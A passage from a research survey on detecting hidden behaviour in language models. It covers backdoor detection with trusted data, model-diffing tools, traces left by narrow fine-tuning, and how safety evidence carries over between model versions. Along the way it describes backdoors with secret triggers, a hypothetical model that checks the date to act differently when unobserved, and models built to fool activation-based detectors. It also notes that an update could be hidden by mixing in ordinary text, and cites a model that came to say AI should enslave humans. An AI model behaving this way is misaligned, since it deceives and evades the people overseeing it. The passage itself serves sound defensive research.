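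The thermometer example shows why this can work, using outputs instead of losses. The function is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the two readings are equal in every trusted example. Raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount leaves every trusted output unchanged, so the trusted data allow large changes of this kind. Raising both weights together changes every trusted output, so the data allow only small changes of that kind. Both kinds of change affect the output at (1, 0). If the large changes are ten times the size of the small ones, that output's correlation with the trusted outputs is only about 0.1, while the trusted outputs correlate perfectly with each other. Keenan and colleagues argue that a hidden mechanism must lie mostly in directions that leave trusted outputs unchanged, since otherwise it would disturb normal answers and ordinary tests would reveal it.

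They tested the method mainly on *backdoors*, planted behaviours that a secret trigger sets off. On image classifiers it averaged 0.93 on a standard measure of effectiveness, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. On language models it scored at least 0.98 on the measure that Johnston and colleagues used, even with models built to fool detectors that read activity.

These results are strong, but a planted trigger is easier to detect because it is absent from the trusted examples. The AI that checks the date would run its check on every trusted example too, so the check would not stand out. The method also needs a trusted set on which the model is known to behave normally, and good answers alone do not establish that when the model's honesty is in question. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adds that a detector may not need to know what each mechanism does, but that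 researchers first need better ways to divide a network into mechanisms.

### Comparing a new version with the old one

When programmers update a large program, they review only the lines that changed. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) describes an attempt to do the same for language models. The tool learns a dictionary of *features*, or recurring patterns of activity, from two models at once. One part of the dictionary holds the features both models share, and two other parts hold the features unique to each model.

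The researchers compared Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with a Llama model from Meta and found a feature in Qwen for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. When they suppressed it, Qwen discussed the Tiananmen Square massacre, which it normally refuses to do. In Llama, they found an "American exceptionalism" feature. Amplifying it made the model assert American superiority, but suppressing it had no notable effect, so it may contribute little to Llama's usual answers. Across five runs, the researchers found the Qwen feature every time and the Llama feature four times.

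A tool like this can find differences that nobody thought to test for, but it can also find thousands of differences, of which only a few may matter. As of March 2026, the researchers had not yet applied it to leading models.

If the new version is a fine-tuned copy of the old one, a much simpler comparison can be enough. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) gave random web text to models before and after fine-tuning on a narrow subject and averaged the difference in their activations over the first five tokens. Adding this difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it wrote made its text resemble the fine-tuning data. For instance, a model trained on false facts about baking answered a request for a joke with instructions for making a cake. An AI agent that saw such results was more than twice as good at identifying the broad purpose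 of the fine-tuning as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

The traces may come largely from how researchers build such test models. When researchers mixed ordinary text into the fine-tuning data, the traces mostly disappeared. A company's real updates use varied data, so they may leave few readable traces, and someone who wanted to hide a change could mix in other text.

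Outsiders can usually see only a model's answers. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, gave pairs of models 1,000 prompts from real users and had another language model describe how the answers differed. This did about as well as a more elaborate method based on features. When they compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite this way, they found that the newer one used more tables, and a count confirmed that the share of answers containing tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%.

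It also found that a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice gave harmful advice, although this appeared in only 3.4% of comparisons. But neither method detected that another model had learned to assume its user was a woman, because the assumption never appeared in its answers to those prompts. Kempf and colleagues conclude that a method that looks only at outputs cannot find a difference that the outputs do not show.

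Every comparison of versions also uses the old version as its standard. If both versions would attack a stranger's software under the same conditions, the comparison will show no difference in that behavior.

### Inherited safety evidence

Companies update models too often to repeat every investigation each time. Suppose a company compresses a model that has held 100 million conversations without a certain kind of harm. By the rule of three, the rate of that harm in similar conversations is at most 3 in 100 million. The company then runs both versions on 10,000 of these conversations and finds no disagreement, so by the same rule they disagree in at most 3 of every 10,000 similar conversations.

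Any harmful answer from the compressed model is either one the original would also have given or a disagreement between the two. The compressed model's rate of harm is therefore at most the sum of the bounds on the original's rate of harm and on the rate of disagreement, which is almost exactly 3 in 10,000. The original's long record contributes practically nothing to this result. The company would have had the same bound if it had checked 10,000 of the compressed model's own conversations for harm and found none. It would need about 100 million comparisons for the original's whole record to carry over to the compressed model.

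This is a worst case, because it treats every disagreement as a possible harm. Comparisons can take less work than safety tests, since a computer can check whether two answers match without judging either. With language models, though, the wording often changes even when only the number format changes, so someone has to decide which differences matter. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also expect compression to make misalignment more likely, because it gives up some accuracy for simplicity.

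OpenAI published a detailed example of partial inheritance when it updated the models behind ChatGPT on 6 August 2026. The safety document for the update, *GPT-5.6* (2026), covers new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, two models OpenAI first released in July. OpenAI reran its main conduct tests and compared the results with those of the ChatGPT model that the update replaced. Sol did about as well in most categories but worse on gore and sexual content, and OpenAI added a filter outside the model for sexual content.

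In simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of Sol's messages that met the safety policy fell from 96.7% to 90.1%, so the share that broke it tripled. But OpenAI saw no increase in bad responses when it tested the model with real users. It released the model and said it would investigate why the two results differed. The simulations were deliberately difficult, and OpenAI warns that their error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. A trial with real users better represents ordinary use, but a limited trial can miss rare cases, which may be the ones the simulations were built to find.

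OpenAI also tested the new versions for dangerous capabilities, but it skipped one of the three biology tests for "Critical" capability, the level above "High". The other two results were already below their thresholds, so under OpenAI's majority rule the third could not change the decision. That reason doesn't assume any similarity between models. The results for hacking skills came from near-final versions, because OpenAI reasoned that no later training had been designed to improve those skills. This is evidence about training, so it goes beyond a role description, but training can have effects it wasn't designed to have. Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, and it sometimes also said that AI should enslave humans.

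OpenAI did not run its tests for AI self-improvement on Sol. It reasoned that Sol performed much like the July version on several tests of intelligence, and that the July version had been below the threshold. OpenAI thus applied the July version's result to Sol because both fit the same role description. This inference is more plausible for a broad capability than for honesty, because scores on different tests of ability tend to rise and fall together.

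A company that wrongly carries over a "High" rating, which requires extra safeguards, takes unnecessary precautions, but one that wrongly carries over a lower rating may omit necessary ones. OpenAI carried over a rating below High for self-improvement, but ran new tests before rating the updated models "High" for biology and hacking.

Other developers do much the same. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports that when the company released Claude Opus 4.1, a modest update of Opus 4, it ran a shortened set of tests to check that the risks had stayed the same. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists further addenda for updated GPT-6 models, including two from October 2026.

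European guidance explicitly allows a safety claim about one model to extend to a similar one. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* does not require a company to publish a summary of its safety report for "similarly safe or safer models". An encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, adds that such models can also be exempt from independent external evaluation, and that the decision depends on comparable benchmark results and a similar design. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a company that trains three models of different sizes together. If the company shows that the largest is safe and applies similar protections to the other two, it can use the largest as evidence that they are safe.

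This is reasonable for risks that grow with ability, since a smaller model can usually do less. It is less reasonable for conduct, because a smaller model can have worse "propensities", which the code's definition of a similar model includes along with capabilities. Haskins and Adams's distilled models were also more fragile than their teachers, which comparing benchmark scores would not have revealed.
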